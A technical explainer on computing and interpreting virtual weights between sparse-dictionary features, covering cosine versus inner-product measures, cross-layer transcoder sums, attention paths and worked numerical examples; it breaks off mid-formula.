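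Neither choice fixes the target's scale. Doubling the target's encoder vector, bias and threshold while halving its decoder vector doubles every weight into it, but doesn't change the ranking of its inputs or each input's share of the pre-activation. Weights into different targets therefore have to be divided by something that scales the same way, such as each target's typical activation, before they can be compared.

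### Why the inner product and not the cosine

Dividing the unit-decoder weight by the norm of the encoder vector gives the cosine of the angle between $d_s$ and $e_t$, which is $1/5.25 \approx 0.19$ in the example. Rescaling either feature doesn't change the cosine, which makes it useful for comparisons. But we have to multiply it by both norms to recover the contribution to the pre-activation, and unlike the inner product, it depends on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream.

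A rotation of the stream, as in the quarter turn discussed earlier, preserves lengths and angles and so can't separate the two quantities. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers all invertible linear maps. If we replace a representation $h$ by $Dh$ and the weights $W$ that read it by $WD^{-1}$, the output is the same, because $WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$. For a source and a target this means

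$$(D\,d_s) \cdot (D^{-\top} e_t) = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

Suppose that $D$ stretches the first coordinate by 2. The first entry of the decoder vector doubles and the first entry of the encoder vector halves, so $d_s = (4, -1, 0.5)$ and $e_t = (0.25, 1, 2)$. The inner product is still $1 - 1 + 1 = 1.0$, but the cosine falls from 0.19 to 0.11. In a real transformer, the normalisation step depends on the length of the residual stream vector, so stretching a coordinate can change what the model computes, and the cosine is less arbitrary than this example suggests. The contribution to $h_t$ still comes from the inner product.

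Cain measured how much such maps can distort cosines in trained networks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, applying an invertible map to the hidden states and its inverse to the next layer left every prediction the same but changed the cosine between pairs of hidden states by 0.13 on average. About eight of each state's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest afterwards. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average change in cosine was 0.05. These cosines compare two hidden states, and $D$ multiplies both, so their inner products change too. The inner product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector stays the same because the two vectors change in opposite ways and the changes cancel.

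For the same reason, the inner product of two decoder vectors depends on the coordinates. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) also points out that a high cosine between two decoder vectors means that the features write in similar directions, which is no evidence that one contributes to the other. In the example, the target's decoder vector could be orthogonal to $d_s$, giving a decoder cosine of zero, and the virtual weight from the source would still be 1.0.

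Similar problems have come up in recommender systems and other models with learned embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that for some regularised linear models the cosines between embeddings are not unique. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that leave the scale free. It accepts the dot product as one solution but recommends constraining the embeddings to length one during training, so that cosine and Euclidean distance are both usable. That argument is reasonable for measuring similarity but weaker for virtual weights, because the length of the encoder vector helps determine how strongly the target responds.

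The next table applies each change to the example, with a mean source activation of 2 before any rescaling.

| Measure | Original | Source: encoder halved, decoder doubled | Target: encoder doubled, decoder halved | First coordinate stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw virtual weight | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight with unit decoder | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Weight × typical activation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
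| Cosine | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The unit-decoder weight changes in the last column because the norm of a decoder vector depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Multiplying by the typical activation avoids this but requires data.

### The matrix for a pair of layers

The matrix product from the previous section collects all the virtual weights from layer $m$ to layer $l$:

$$V = W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{m}.$$

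If $a^{m}$ is the vector of source activations, $V a^{m}$ contains the total that the features of layer $m$ add directly to each pre-activation in layer $l$. Row $t$ lists the weights into target $t$ from every source, and column $s$ lists the weights from source $s$ to every target. (The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is $V_{st}$, whose subscripts name the source first.)

Add a second source with decoder vector $(0, 1, -1)$ and a second target with encoder vector $(1, 2, 0)$ to the example. The matrix is then

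$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, the two sources have opposite effects on the first target. The zero in the second row means that the first source has no direct effect on the second target, although the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector share nonzero coordinates. With activations of 3 and 1, the sources together add 2 to each target.

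The formula assumes that encoder vectors are rows and decoder vectors are columns. *Circuit Insights* stores them the other way round, so the product there is $W_{\text{dec}}W_{\text{enc}}$, with sources in the rows. *Metonymic Circuits* stores both as rows. When the two transcoders have the same number of features, $V$ is square, so software will not report an error if someone confuses its rows with its columns or multiplies the later layer's decoders by the earlier layer's encoders. Computing one entry separately as $d_s \cdot e_t$ catches both mistakes.

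A single row of the weight matrix is often enough. *Circuit Insights* computes one by multiplying a target feature's encoder vector by the whole decoder matrix of an earlier layer. The GPT2-small transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues have 24,576 features per layer, and the model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a row takes about 19 million multiplications. The matrices for all 66 pairs of layers have about 40 billion entries in total.

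The same products also give weights to and from tokens, as in the earlier examples with embeddings and unembeddings. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer without normalisation in terms of the weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. Writing out all these products increased the number of parameters from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

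The sign of an entry has the same meaning on every prompt, because activations are never negative and rescaling uses only positive factors. An active source feature raises the target's pre-activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Negative weights are easy to miss when analyzing single prompts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in which features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression succeeds, the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the researchers' graphs omit inactive features by default. The matrix still contains the negative weight if the suppression runs directly along the residual stream.

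## Summing decoder vectors over layers in a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer feature writes to the residual stream at several layers, and a later feature can read only the writes that come before it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore define the virtual weight between two such features with a sum. For a source $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ in layer $\ell_t$,

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

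where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ uses for the output of MLP $\ell$. The sum runs from the source's own layer up to the layer before the target's.

### Where the sum starts and stops

Both limits follow from the order in which layers read and write. If the CLT's reconstructions $\hat{y}^{k}$ replace the MLP outputs in the earlier expansion of the target's pre-activation, their total contribution is

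$$\sum_{k=1}^{\ell_t-1} e_t \cdot \hat{y}^{k}.$$

This sum stops at $\ell_t - 1$ because the target reads the stream before MLP $\ell_t$ adds its output. The lower limit arises because $\hat{y}^{k}$ contains a term $a_s d_s^{\,k}$ only if $k \geq \ell_s$. Collecting the source's terms gives

$$\sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} a_s\,(d_s^{\,k}\cdot e_t) = a_s V_{st}.$$

The activation $a_s$ can move outside the sum because it scales every decoder vector. (Anyone who rescales a cross-layer feature must for the same reason multiply all its decoder vectors by the same factor.)

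The sum has $\ell_t - \ell_s$ terms, so it should have one term for features in adjacent layers and none for features in the same layer.

Ameisen and colleagues write the range of the sum as $s \leq \ell < t$, using the features' names to stand for their layers, but their formula for attributions on a single prompt has $\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t$. Chen and colleagues, who use the same weights for vision transformers, describe the range as all intermediate layers between $s$ and $t$. A reader could take this to exclude the source's own layer, which would omit a term from the sum.

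### A worked example

Let the source be in layer 2 and the target in layer 5, with $e_t = (0.5, 1, 2)$ as before.

| Layer written to | Decoder vector | Inner product with $e_t$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | (−2, 0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The target can read the writes to layers 2, 3 and 4, so $V_{st}$ is the sum of those three decoder vectors' dot products with $e_t$, which is 1.0. Adding the vectors before multiplying gives the same result, since $(0, 0.5, 0.25) \cdot e_t = 1.0$.

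Wrongly including the layer-5 decoder gives 4.5, and forgetting the layer-2 decoder gives 0.0. Neither mistake raises an error, because all the decoder vectors have the same number of entries. If a library stores each feature's decoder vectors in a list that starts at the feature's own layer, the sum uses the first $\ell_t - \ell_s$ vectors. If the list has a position for every layer of the model, the sum uses positions $\ell_s$ to $\ell_t - 1$. In Python this is the slice from $\ell_s$ to $\ell_t$, which excludes its end point.

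The contributions from layers 3 and 4 cancel. A small virtual weight can therefore mean either that the source never writes along the target's encoder vector or that it does and later writes the opposite, and only the separate contributions show which. In the example, the decoder vector for layer 4 points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the one for layer 2 (their cosine is −0.98), so the feature removes much of what it first wrote.

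The weight also depends on how deep the target is. A target in layer 4 with the same encoder vector has a weight of 2.5, and one in layer 6 has a weight of 4.5, as the running total shows. With per-layer transcoders, all these targets would have the same weight from the source. Depth matters more for some features than for others. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, some have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most are in between. Once a feature has made its last substantial write, its weight to a given encoder vector stays roughly constant in later layers.

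To compute the weight from a feature to an output token, sum all of the feature's decoder vectors, including the one for the last layer, because the unembedding reads the residual stream after every MLP has written to it. Decoder vectors for the last MLP affect only these output weights, not weights between features.

### Computing the weights with running sums

Neighbouring target layers share most of their terms, so it would be wasteful to start each sum from scratch. The following procedure goes through the decoder matrices once:

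1. Choose a source layer $m$ and set a matrix $R$ of the same shape as one decoder matrix to zero.
2. For the next target layer $l$, starting with $m+1$, add $W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to l-1}$ to $R$. Each column of $R$ is now one source's summed decoder vector for targets in layer $l$.
3. Multiply the encoder vectors of the chosen targets in layer $l$ by $R$. One encoder vector gives the weights from all the features of layer $m$ to that target.
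4. Save the largest positive and negative weights, discard the rest, and return to step 2 until the last layer.
5. Repeat for the other source layers.

For all targets in a CLT of 17 layers, this takes 136 matrix products, one for each pair of layers. Multiplying the encoders by every decoder matrix separately would take 816. The separate products are still useful for a single target, because they show each layer's contribution. Keeping $R$ in 32-bit numbers is safer even if the decoders are stored in 16 bits, since rounding errors matter more when large terms cancel.

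Step 4 has to discard most of the weights because the full table is very large. If the 10 million features of the largest CLT for the 18-layer model are spread evenly over the CLT's 17 layers, each layer has about 588,000 features. There are 136 pairs of layers, so there are $136 \times 588{,}000^2 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{13}$ pairs of features in different layers. At two bytes per weight, the table would take 94 terabytes.

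The next table shows the same calculation for some open models. Its second row describes a CLT for Gemma-2-2B whose features users can browse on the website Neuronpedia.

| CLT | Layers | Features per layer | Decoder matrices | Virtual weights | Size at 2 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | 17 | about 588,000 | 153 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 94 TB |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | 26 | about 98,000 | 351 | 3.1 × 10¹² | 6 TB |
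| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 32,768 | 666 | 6.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 TB |
| Draye and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 65,536 | 136 | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 TB |

The decoders are much smaller than the table. In the Llama CLT they contain about 18 billion numbers, or 37 gigabytes at two bytes each, for a model with roughly one billion parameters. To find all the weights into one target in the model's last layer, a program has to read 120 decoder matrices, about 32 gigabytes. Once it has summed them, the inner products need only about 2 billion multiplications, so reading the decoders is likely to take longer than the arithmetic.

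### How open tools store and label decoders

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for tracing circuits. By default, it leaves the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed, which keeps memory use close to that of the original model. According to the library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, this lazy loading requires weights in the library's own format, and users can build a local cache in that format. A program can compute virtual weights in the same way, by loading one decoder matrix, adding it to the running sum and releasing it.

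Training code often saves time by decoding only the active features. Draye and colleagues, for example, look up only those features' decoder vectors for each token. This doesn't work for virtual weights, which don't depend on the token, so their calculation must include every feature unless the researcher picks a subset beforehand.

How the decoders are divided among GPUs determines whether each GPU can compute virtual weights on its own. Draye and colleagues divide them by feature, so each GPU has all the decoder vectors of its own features and can compute their virtual weights alone, given the target's encoder vector. In the training setup of Zhuo and colleagues, each GPU instead holds some of the coordinates of every decoder vector, so it can compute only part of each inner product, and the parts have to be added together.

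Layer labels differ too. Neuronpedia identifies a feature of the Gemma-2-2B CLT by the layer where it reads and its number within that layer, and labels the reading point "Resid Mid", which corresponds to $x_{\text{mid}}$. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents CLTs for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, counts layers from 0, starting with the first block after the embedding. Either convention gives the right sum if the source, the target and the decoders all follow the same one.

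A mismatch of units is harder to spot. Training code usually rescales the MLP outputs of each layer to a common size, so that layers with large outputs don't dominate the loss. McDougall and colleagues undo this scaling in the weights they release. If a set of weights still uses the rescaled units, one has to multiply each decoder vector by its output layer's scaling factor before summing. If the training code had divided the outputs of MLP 3 by 2 in the worked example, the stored vector $(0, 1, 0.25)$ would stand for $(0, 2, 0.5)$. Its contribution would be 3.0 instead of 1.5, and $V_{st}$ would rise from 1.0 to 2.5. A wrong positive factor changes only the size of a weight computed from a single decoder vector, but it can also change the sign of a sum over layers.

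### When one weight stands for several steps

A per-layer feature for Copenhagen may activate a similar feature in the next layer, which activates another in the layer after that. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification and suggest that it is related to the growth of the residual stream, whose norm increases exponentially with depth in many models. Each layer's normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer additions, so the model has to keep rewriting information that later layers use.

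A large virtual weight between per-layer features can be a sign that the later feature repeats the earlier one. McDougall and colleagues built the starting weights for their multi-layer dictionaries from features in single-layer dictionaries. They looked for near-duplicates in later layers by taking the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which is the per-layer virtual weight. They avoided picking the later features that scored highest with a feature they had already picked.

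A CLT can represent the whole chain with one feature that writes at every layer. Its virtual weight to a late target includes the original write and all the rewrites, which in a per-layer graph would arrive through separate features. This shortens the paths from the input tokens to the output. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT with 10 million features, against 3.7 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. They scale the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to one, multiply the edges along a path to get its strength, and compare the influence of paths of each length. These edges also include routes through attention, so the figures describe whole attribution graphs, not virtual weights alone.

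For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer transcoders contains a path of length 7 with only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces them to features of layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, because readers don't have to work out which features are copies of each other. The CLT also protects against gaps in the path. If a per-layer transcoder lacks one of the intermediate features, a researcher tracing the path backwards can't get past that layer.

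In the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the following layers. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues consider the CLT unfaithful to the original model to the extent that the interactions also occur in that model.

The formula shows why a CLT feature can't take part in such an exchange. Its later writes are fixed multiples of an activation computed at layer $\ell_s$, so nothing between $\ell_s$ and a later layer can strengthen or weaken them. The real MLP at that later layer, however, reads a stream that includes what the intervening layers added. Only the decoder vector for the source's own layer helps reconstruct the output of an MLP that reads the stream at the same point as the feature. In the worked example, that decoder vector contributes 1.0 to the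 weight. The other terms, 1.5 and −1.5, depend on the assumption that the outputs of MLPs 3 and 4 were predictable at layer 2.

The difference also matters for experiments on the original model, where the output of MLP 2 may partly cause the output of MLP 3. If a researcher adds a feature's layer-2 decoder vector to the residual stream and later adds its layer-3 decoder vector, MLP 3 may also respond to the first addition, so the experiment counts the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding the MLPs to those values up to a chosen layer.

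### Do CLTs learn shortcuts?

Merging repeated features is harmless if the later layers only repeat the earlier ones. But in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that the training loss also rewards CLTs for skipping intermediate steps that the model actually performs.

They demonstrate this on a small network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

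$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ equals 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only if both XORs are true. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps and can't produce it without $i$.

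Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, none of the CLT's second-layer features ever activated. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly through their decoder vectors for the second layer. Four activated on the input combinations for which the whole expression is true, and the other four each activated when one of the XORs was false. Since no second-layer feature is ever active, this CLT has no virtual weight that describes the real connection from the first layer to the second.

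The incentive comes from the joint norm in the sparsity penalty. Four decoder vectors of length 1, whether orthogonal or parallel, have a joint norm of 2 rather than 4, because the joint norm is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Since the tanh also levels off, adding a decoder vector to an active feature increases the penalty only slightly, whereas activating another feature in a later layer increases it by nearly a full unit.

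If this incentive matters in language models, CLTs should rely disproportionately on early features. In CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders that they trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from features in its first two layers, while the contributions of per-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly. The GPT-2 comparison is better evidence because the two kinds of transcoder were trained in matching ways, whereas the Gemma dictionaries came from two different groups.

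The pattern is less extreme in Qwen3-8B-Base, where early features do extra work but don't dominate the computation. The CLT of Zhuo and colleagues has an average budget of 10 active features per layer and token. It uses 13.8 in layer 3, more than they would expect given how easy that layer is to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. But the number peaks at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and their JumpReLU version peaks in the same layer.

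Lange and colleagues also give an example in which the explanation depends on the choice of transcoder. In the text of the MIT software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders contain features for words related to selling and others that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and similar steering worked on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph connected the output mainly to features in the first two layers. A researcher with only the CLT would conclude that the model had simply memorised the licence. The steering results suggest that general grammatical features are also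 involved, but they don't establish the full mechanism. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

One reader objected that a single-layer network could compute the toy function just as well, and asked whether the skipped step matters. Lange and colleagues replied that the purpose of a CLT is to find out how the original model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction doesn't reveal. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network with values other than +1 and −1. The reply from Lange and colleagues is more relevant to virtual weights, because researchers read these weights as claims about mechanism.

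Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard either. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers use a small network that computes absolute values to show that ordinary transcoders can also depart from the mechanism they approximate. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both kinds of replacement model and compared the effects with those in the original model. Both kinds matched the directions of the original effects about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. An analyst who finds a step in one kind of graph but not the other therefore has to test it in the original model.

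Lange and colleagues recommend blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should persist if the layers only repeat the same feature, but fail if they perform a two-step computation. They also suggest checking whether the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly orthogonal to the later layer's output, which would indicate a separate intermediate feature. Comparing a CLT feature's decoder vectors across layers can help to choose which connections to test. We would expect amplification to produce similar directions, while a large change in direction may indicate a step that the CLT has combined into a single feature.

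Their preferred change to training is to add the norms of the decoder vectors separately, so that four vectors of length 1 would count as 4. Hansen tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. A possible reason is that the tanh also limits the penalty on the larger norm. The other main proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers, such as the next five. In a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Virtual weights would also become simpler, because a source's summed decoder vector would stop changing after its last permitted write. A feature could still skip steps within its window, but it could no longer write an answer directly into a distant layer.

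## Why the weight is exact only on paths that bypass attention

Attention heads also carry a source feature's output to its target, and none of the calculations so far include them. In the example with a source in layer 2 and a target in layer 5, the heads of layers 3, 4 and 5 read the residual stream after the source has written to it, and they add their own outputs before the target reads. A head can therefore pass on a transformed copy of what the source wrote. $V_{st}$ is exact for the part of the source's output that reaches the target directly through the residual stream, but it doesn't include the heads' copies, whose size changes with the prompt.

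### Three kinds of path

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path by which one feature influences another on a given prompt. A residual-direct path runs from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through the residual stream alone, at one token position. An attention-direct path connects the same vectors but passes through one or more attention heads. An indirect path passes through at least one other feature.

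One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" excite features at the end of the prompt that promote a D in the right place, and these excite a feature for saying "DAG". The influence from "Digital" to the D features is attention-direct, because only an attention head can move it between positions. "Digital" influences the "DAG" feature indirectly, through the D features.

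The word "National" has hardly any influence in Ameisen and colleagues' graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, and none of the three kinds of path includes that effect.

### The edge formula and its expansion

To measure these influences on a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement model, in which CLT features take the place of the original model's MLP layers. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, along with the normalisation factors. (A head's attention pattern is the set of weights with which it reads from each position.) Each head is then a linear map, and a target's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. In the notation used so far, the contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

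$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t \cdot \big(J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}\big).$$

This number is the attribution, which labels the edge between the two features in an attribution graph. The matrix $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian that maps a change in the stream at the source's position, just after MLP $\ell$ has written, to the resulting change at the target's position, just before the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with all MLP outputs held constant, so the edge excludes indirect paths, which appear in the graph as chains of two or more edges.

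The Jacobian is a sum over paths. Between the write to layer $\ell$ and the target's read there is one attention layer for each of the layers $\ell+1$ to $\ell_t$, and a path takes one step at each of them:

$$J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths}} \pi_{\ell_t}\cdots\pi_{\ell+2}\,\pi_{\ell+1}, \qquad \pi_k = I \quad\text{or}\quad \pi_k = \alpha_k\,W_{OV}^{h_k}.$$

If the path stays in the residual stream at layer $k$, the step is the identity matrix $I$. If it goes through head $h_k$, the step is the head's OV matrix multiplied by $\alpha_k$, the head's attention weight from the step's destination position to its source position. The OV matrix is the product of the head's output and value matrices, a fixed linear map that the head applies to everything it moves.

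For each decoder vector, one path consists only of identity steps. On that path $J_\ell$ is replaced by $I$, and adding up the decoder vectors gives

$$a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t\cdot d_s^{\,\ell} = a_s V_{st}.$$

Every other path contains at least one attention weight, which the model recomputes for each prompt, so $V_{st}$ is the only weight that can be applied using nothing from the prompt except the source's activation.

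Identity steps can't move information between token positions, so if the source is active on one token and the target on a later one, $V_{st}$ contributes nothing to the edge between them, however large it is.

### Adding one head to the example

In the layer-2-to-5 example, the source has an activation of 3, the decoder vectors for layers 2 to 4 sum to $(0, 0.5, 0.25)$, and the encoder vector is $e_t = (0.5, 1, 2)$, so $V_{st} = 1.0$. We now add a single head in layer 5. Its OV matrix has one nonzero entry, a 4 that maps coordinate 2 of the stream to coordinate 3.

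The head turns the summed decoder vector into $(0, 0, 2)$, because $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The inner product with $e_t$ is $2 \times 2 = 4.0$. This number depends only on trained weights, just as $V_{st}$ does, but the head scales it by its attention weight $\alpha$. If both features are at the same position, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = 3\,(1.0 + 4.0\,\alpha).$$

| Attention from the position to itself | Residual-direct part | Attention-direct part | Edge |
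|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |

Attention can contribute to an edge even when both features are at the same position, because a head can attend to the position it writes to. At the first token of a prompt, the head can attend only to that token, so its attention weight is 1 and the edge is 15.0. If the source feature is at an earlier position and the head attends to it with a weight of 0.9, the edge is 10.8 and comes entirely from attention.

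The head's layer also matters, because a head can pass on only what the source has already written. If the same head were in layer 4, it would read the sum of the decoder vectors for layers 2 and 3, which is $(2, 0, 0.75)$. Coordinate 2 of this sum is zero, so the fixed product would also be zero. In layer 3, the head would read only the layer 2 decoder vector, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and the product would be $-8.0$. With an attention weight of 0.25, the edge would then be $3\,(1.0 - 2.0) = -3.0$, even though the virtual weight is positive. The sign of $V_{st}$ gives the direction of the source's effect on the target along the residual stream, but the whole edge can have the opposite sign.

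Anyone who has both the weights and an attribution graph can check how much this matters for a particular pair. Subtracting $a_s V_{st}$ from a same-position edge leaves the attention-direct part. (The two numbers must use the same treatment of normalisation.)

### Counting the routes

Suppose the model has 8 heads in every layer. At each attention layer, a path can go through one of the heads or bypass them all, which makes 9 choices. There are three attention layers between the layer 2 decoder vector and a target in layer 5, so $9^3 = 729$ direct routes connect them at the same position. One route bypasses attention, 24 go through a single head, 192 through two and 512 through three. All of these routes stay at one position because attention never carries anything to an earlier token.

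The layer-3 decoder vector adds 81 routes and the layer-4 decoder vector adds 9, for a total of 819. $V_{st}$ covers three of them, one for each decoder vector. If the target is one token later than the source, the layer-2 decoder vector alone has 1,944 routes, all of which go through attention.

The number of routes doesn't indicate their strength. One backward pass from the target's encoder vector adds up all the routes, so the computation needed for a graph grows only in proportion to the number of active features, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Splitting the total into separate routes is harder. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, and that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this. GPT2-small has 12 heads in each layer,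 so a feature in its first MLP has $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, same-position routes to a feature in its eleventh MLP.

### Multiplying through a chosen head

If one head is known to matter, we can calculate its fixed product for any pair of features. Dunefsky and colleagues do this by moving the encoder vector instead of the decoder vectors. They write the contribution of an earlier position to the target through head $h$ as

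$$\alpha\,\Big(\big(W_{OV}^{h}\big)^{\top} e_t\Big)\cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the residual stream that the head reads at the earlier position. The vector $(W_{OV}^{h})^{\top} e_t$ works like an encoder vector for the target at that position. In the example it is $(0, 8, 0)$, and its inner product with the summed decoder vector is again 4.0. Once we have this vector, a single multiplication by a decoder matrix gives the weights from all the features of an earlier layer. With a CLT, the sum of decoder vectors has to stop at the layer before the head's, as the example showed.

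Dunefsky and colleagues applied the method to a GPT2-small behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied at the level of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model predicts a year after 1737. Using attributions on one such prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues identified features of MLP 10, which received input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9 (counting from 0). Hanna, Liu and Variengien had also found MLP 10 important.

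Dunefsky and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts of the same form, one for each possible pair of final digits in the first year, and took the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across them. On these prompts, the strongest inputs through the head came from MLP 0 features whose encoder vectors respond most strongly to two-digit numbers. When the researchers ranked the MLP 0 features by the fixed products alone, which require no prompt, the top features again had two-digit numbers among the tokens they respond to most strongly. They hadn't expected this, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

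The three features that varied most also fit the behaviour. Each is most active when the first year falls in a certain range, and it promotes years after that range and inhibits years before it. With fewer than 24 units kept in MLP 10, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made the result much worse, apparently because that feature promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model.

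The study is good evidence that a decoder–OV–encoder product can pick out the right sources. It is weaker evidence that circuits can be found from weights alone, because the head and the target features had already been chosen using activations on prompts. GPT2-small has 120 attention heads between MLP 0 and MLP 10, and each gives a separate matrix of feature-to-feature weights.

Ameisen and colleagues see two obstacles to using such products for every head. The products describe only routes through one head, and in this case there are another 6,480 chains of two heads. The products also have no effect unless the head attends to the right position. The greater-than study doesn't explain why head 1 of layer 9 attends from the end of the prompt to the first year, and Dunefsky and colleagues list their fixed attention patterns as a limitation.

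### Six families of fixed weights in a one-layer model

In a small enough model, we can write out the weights for all the heads, including the weights that determine where they attend. Turner, Wu and Batson do this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and no normalisation. They replace its MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features and rewrite the whole model as six families of virtual weights.

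The next table lists them. $W_E$ contains the token and position embeddings, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $W_{QK}^h$ combines the query and key matrices of head $h$. Logits are the model's output scores for the next token.

| Family | Matrix product | Weights (millions) | What scales a weight on a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | $W_U W_E$ | 21.0 | Presence of the token |
| Tokens→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 21.0 | Presence of the token |
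| Features→Logits | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 16.8 | Activation of the feature |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ | 83.9 | Head's total attention to the token |
| Tokens→OV→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{OV}^h W_E$ | 83.9 | Head's total attention to the token |
| QK | $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$ | 104.9 | Presence of both tokens |

Families with OV or QK in their names have a separate matrix for each head. They contain about 82% of the weights, so a list of residual-direct weights would leave out most of this model's weights. There is no Features→Features family because all the features are in the same layer.

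The families without $W_{\text{enc}}$ or $W_{\text{dec}}$ come from Elhage and colleagues, who expanded one-layer models that had attention but no MLP. In those models, a head attends from the current token B to an earlier token A, which changes the probability that token C comes next.

In the rewritten model, a head's attention pattern is applied to the tokens before any OV weight comes in. Let $t_k$ be the vector that marks which token and which position stand at place $k$ in the prompt. For a head $h$ at place $q$, Turner, Wu and Batson define a "moved token",

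$$m_q^{(h)} = \sum_{k\le q}\alpha_{qk}^{h}\,t_k,$$

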